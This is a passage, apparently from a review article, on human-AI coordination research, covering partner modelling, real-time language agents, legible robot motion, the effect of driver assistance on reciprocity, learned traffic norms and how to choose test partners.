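where *z* is the task part's summary of the situation. Suppose only levers 2 and 4 out of four give a prize, and only if both players choose the same one. The task part might give those two levers equal weight and the others none. If the partner part has learned to favour lever 2 by 9 to 1, so does the agent. With a new partner, the agent replaces only the partner part, so it does not waste attempts on levers 1 and 3. To keep the two kinds of knowledge apart, training pushes the task part towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners.

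The method also lets an agent apply what it knows about a partner to a new task, which is useful only if partners keep their conventions. Shih and his co-authors tested this assumption with 23 pairs of people who played a lever game and then a changed version of it. Pairs choosing between two good levers matched on their first try much more often if they had already faced a choice between the same two.

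Agents with separate parts generally adapted better than the alternatives, but the researchers tested them only with scripted partners, self-play agents and partners modelled on data from the human study. The method also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict their choices in others. That would be a poor assumption on real roads, where a driver who keeps left on one street will keep left on the next.

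Sometimes people do much of the adapting. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) found that participants did comparably well with a rule-based agent and with agents that had learned by trial and error, although the rule-based agent came closest to human decisions and movements. An agent may not need to behave like a person when people can easily adjust to it.

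### Responding in time

Working out a partner's habits takes time, and the partner keeps acting in the meantime. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, studied this problem in a harder version of Overcooked, where beef burns and orders expire. When language models played alone, the small ones responded quickly but achieved little, while reasoning models were so slow that they scored below many smaller models. All of the language models scored below a program with fixed rules.

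The researchers then built DPT-Agent, which combines rules with a language model. The rules choose an action for each situation, so the agent never has to wait. In the background, the language model describes the partner's habits, reviews how the game is going and writes code that changes the rules.

The table shows scores with scripted partners when OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the reasoning. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

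| Reasoning setting | Score with ReAct | Score with DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 51 |
| Medium | −10 | 60 |
| High | −43 | 55 |

The model scored lower the more it reasoned with ReAct, but extra reasoning made little difference with DPT-Agent because the rules kept the agent working while the model reasoned.

The researchers also analysed games that 68 students played with agents running on the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. DPT-Agent averaged 112 points on one map and 161 on the other, compared with 99 and 115 for a version of ReAct that also had the rules. Inferring the partner's habits added only about 8 points on each map, which is within the margin of error. On the second map, students preferred the version without this inference, and most of the gain came from reviewing strategy in the background.

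The rules serve as the agent's intuition. It needs them because time is short, whether or not people make decisions the same way. More computation can still help if it runs before the game or alongside it.

### Making intentions clear

S# made its plans clear by tying its messages to its intended moves. A robot can also show its intentions by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which helps an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. Designers often confuse the two.

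Suppose a robot's hand starts 10 units from a green cup and 10 units from a red one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who applies Bayes' rule and considers inefficient paths exponentially less likely. If efficiency means a short path, and the observer considers only the shortest way to finish the movement, the odds that the hand is going to the green cup are

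e^(remaining distance to red − remaining distance to green).

The table compares two ways of reaching for the green cup after the hand has moved 3 units.

| Movement | Distance left to green | Distance left to red | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards green | 7.0 | 7.5 | 62% |
| Angled away from red | 7.3 | 8.4 | 75% |

The second path is 0.3 units longer, but it reveals the goal sooner. However, Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerated motion confuses people when it differs too much from what they expect, and makes them less confident about what the robot is doing. Their planner therefore limits how far the path can stray from the expected one.

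Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in similar directions, an efficient movement doesn't show the user which one the robot has inferred, so the user keeps steering even when the robot is right. Liu and colleagues instead have the robot choose the movement that maximises

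λ × legibility + closeness to the object.

Legibility here is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is how likely someone who wanted the inferred object would be to make the movement, and the denominator is how likely someone who wanted the most easily confused alternative would be to make it. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary efficient help. In studies with 20 people using a simulation and 15 using a real robot arm, legible help made the robot's inferences easier to understand and reduced the effort of steering.

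Other studies suggest that the most efficient action for an agent is not always best for its team. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), teams whose agents could act legibly worked more efficiently than teams whose agents only acted optimally. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that an agent designed to consider its human partner did as well as one that maximised performance, and sometimes better. People also preferred agents that considered their intentions.

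### Protecting habits between people

A machine can help each of its users and also change how they treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of people used the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%. Players earned more the sooner they reached the far end, and nothing for a round if they crashed and never got there.

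Payoffs with the same structure show how driver assistance changes the game. The numbers are one driver's payoffs.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0 | 10 |
| **Give way** | 6 | 6 |

Drivers who take turns giving way average 8 points. If both cars swerve automatically to avoid a crash, and each driver loses 3 points when this happens, then drivers who both go straight get 7 each instead of 0. Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does. This turns a coordination problem into a social dilemma, because the drivers end up with 7 each when they could have averaged 8 by taking turns. But if each driver loses only 1 point from the automatic swerve, both get 9 by going straight, and taking turns is no longer worthwhile.

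The experiment compared automatic steering with automatic braking, which stopped the car once but left the driver to decide who should give way. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
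| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Steering assistance eliminated turn-taking, but players who had it crashed less and earned more than players in any other condition, including those who took turns. Giving up turn-taking may therefore have been a sensible response to the new payoffs.

Two other results are more worrying. With both kinds of assistance, the cars lost so much time that players would have earned most by taking turns, but players rarely did so, even when they could send messages. In another test, 15 pairs played five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They gave way no more often without it, even though they could now crash head-on. The habit of giving way might have recovered with more than five rounds of practice.

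Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether a machine supports people's decisions or replaces them. Braking assistance gave drivers more time to respond to each other. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 35% to 49%. Automatic steering also prevents injuries, so designers can't always choose support over replacement, but they can check which habits people would need if the steering failed.

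### Informal rules of the road

Driverless cars face all four problems. Traffic law doesn't settle every merge or crossing. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes these manoeuvres as quick negotiations, in which drivers communicate through their movements as well as by signalling or honking. Drivers who are too cautious or too aggressive can annoy others or be misunderstood.

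Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, studied these negotiations in a computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross an intersection first. Players lost points if they changed speed, and they lost far more if they collided, especially the player controlling the pedestrian. The researchers recorded 3,456 crossings by 96 people.

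They then asked five language models what they would do at selected moments in these recordings. Three, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, made collisions more likely but went first no more often than people did. GPT-5.4-Mini avoided collisions but gave way too often. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention before acting brought no significant improvement, and telling them to avoid risk made them too timid.

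Yang and colleagues found three differences between good and bad crossings. In good crossings, it was clear early on who would go first, the player with the better position and speed usually did, and one player claimed priority while the other yielded. The researchers measured this last pattern with an angle for each player, from 0° for caring only about one's own payoff to 90° for caring only about the other's. In good crossings, the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower sum meant that both players were pushing ahead, and a higher one that both were holding back.

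When the prompt included these principles, the three reckless models had fewer predicted collisions than people and went first about as often. Language models respond too slowly for live play, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to reproduce their choices. In live games, a person and one of these programs together scored nearly four times as much as a person and the baseline strategy, and 43% more than two people.

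The models played much better when they had information about how people settle priority, whereas telling them to reason about intentions did not help. However, the game had only two players and no physical danger. The results don't show how a driverless car would perform in real traffic, where it has to deal with many people at once and can't ask them to take part in an experiment.

### When copying people is a mistake

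An agent that copied people faithfully would also copy their bad habits. Many of the people who played with S#, for example, broke agreements and ended up worse off. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking for what distinguished successful crossings instead of imitating all of them, which may be why their programs could do better than pairs of people.

But a norm that succeeds in a game can still be unfair. Even when the starting positions and speeds favoured neither player, the car was more likely to go first, since the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. A driverless car that learned this pattern would drive as though the more vulnerable person will yield. City officials might want cars to yield to pedestrians instead, and could require this of driverless cars even if human drivers often fail to do it.

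Norms also vary from place to place. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver turning left at a traffic light goes before the oncoming cars. A car that doesn't know the custom may confuse a driver waiting to turn in Pittsburgh, and a car that follows it elsewhere could cause a crash. The custom conflicts with the usual rule that turning drivers must yield, so a manufacturer might reasonably build cars that recognise it and let others use it, but never use it themselves.

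What counts as cooperative also depends on the relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to discuss a user's loneliness. Refusing would be a failure in a mental health app but could be appropriate for a maths tutor. A model that has learned how people behave on average may not be able to identify which role it is supposed to play.

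Sometimes it is better to teach people and machines a new convention. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, use standard phrases because ordinary conversation leaves too much room for misunderstanding. A new convention makes most sense when existing customs conflict, mistakes are dangerous and the same people will use the system often enough to justify the training. Factory workers can learn what a robot's lights mean, but a pedestrian meeting a driverless car for the first time has had no chance to learn its signals. Signals to strangers have to use something they already understand, such as the message "Go ahead", which worked in Shirado's experiment.

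A written rule isn't enough if the machine can't apply it, as DeepSeek-R1's trouble with the written Hanabi conventions showed.

### Choosing test partners

Testing an agent with other agents costs less than testing it with people. Tests with separately trained agents can quickly expose a private code, and an agent that fails them will probably fail with people too. Success is less informative, since one Hanabi agent did well with separately trained agents but badly with people.

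Tests between AI agents can still help predict which partners people will like. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with various agents. The final score predicted people's preferences less well than several other measures, including how well an agent teamed up with other AI. A designer who tested only for high scores could therefore choose a partner that people would rather not work with.

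Human proxies come closer to real behaviour, and researchers can use them thousands of times, but they tend to keep common habits and lose distinctive ones, such as indirect hints in Hanabi. The convention gap can help reveal this loss. Recordings have a further weakness because the recorded person can't react. When Yang and colleagues tested language models on recorded crossings, a pedestrian who would have stopped for a reckless car kept walking.

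Testing an AI partner with people is the only way to learn how people will respond to it, but participants can adapt to its faults and so hide them. Short sessions may also miss problems that appear once the novelty wears off, and participants from one country can't represent everyone who will use the system.

The setting can matter as much as the partner. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the driving game with 120 pairs, using either robot cars or virtual ones. Without automatic steering, messages raised turn-taking from 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds with robot cars, but only from 15.3% to 17.3% with virtual cars. A designer who tested only virtual cars would have concluded that messages were hardly worth adding. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting.

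Tests also need to measure more than task performance while the machine is helping. Yasseri and colleagues point out that immediate performance would not have revealed the loss of reciprocity in the first driving experiment. Shirado's group had to switch off the assistance and keep watching how the two people treated each other to find that the loss persisted.
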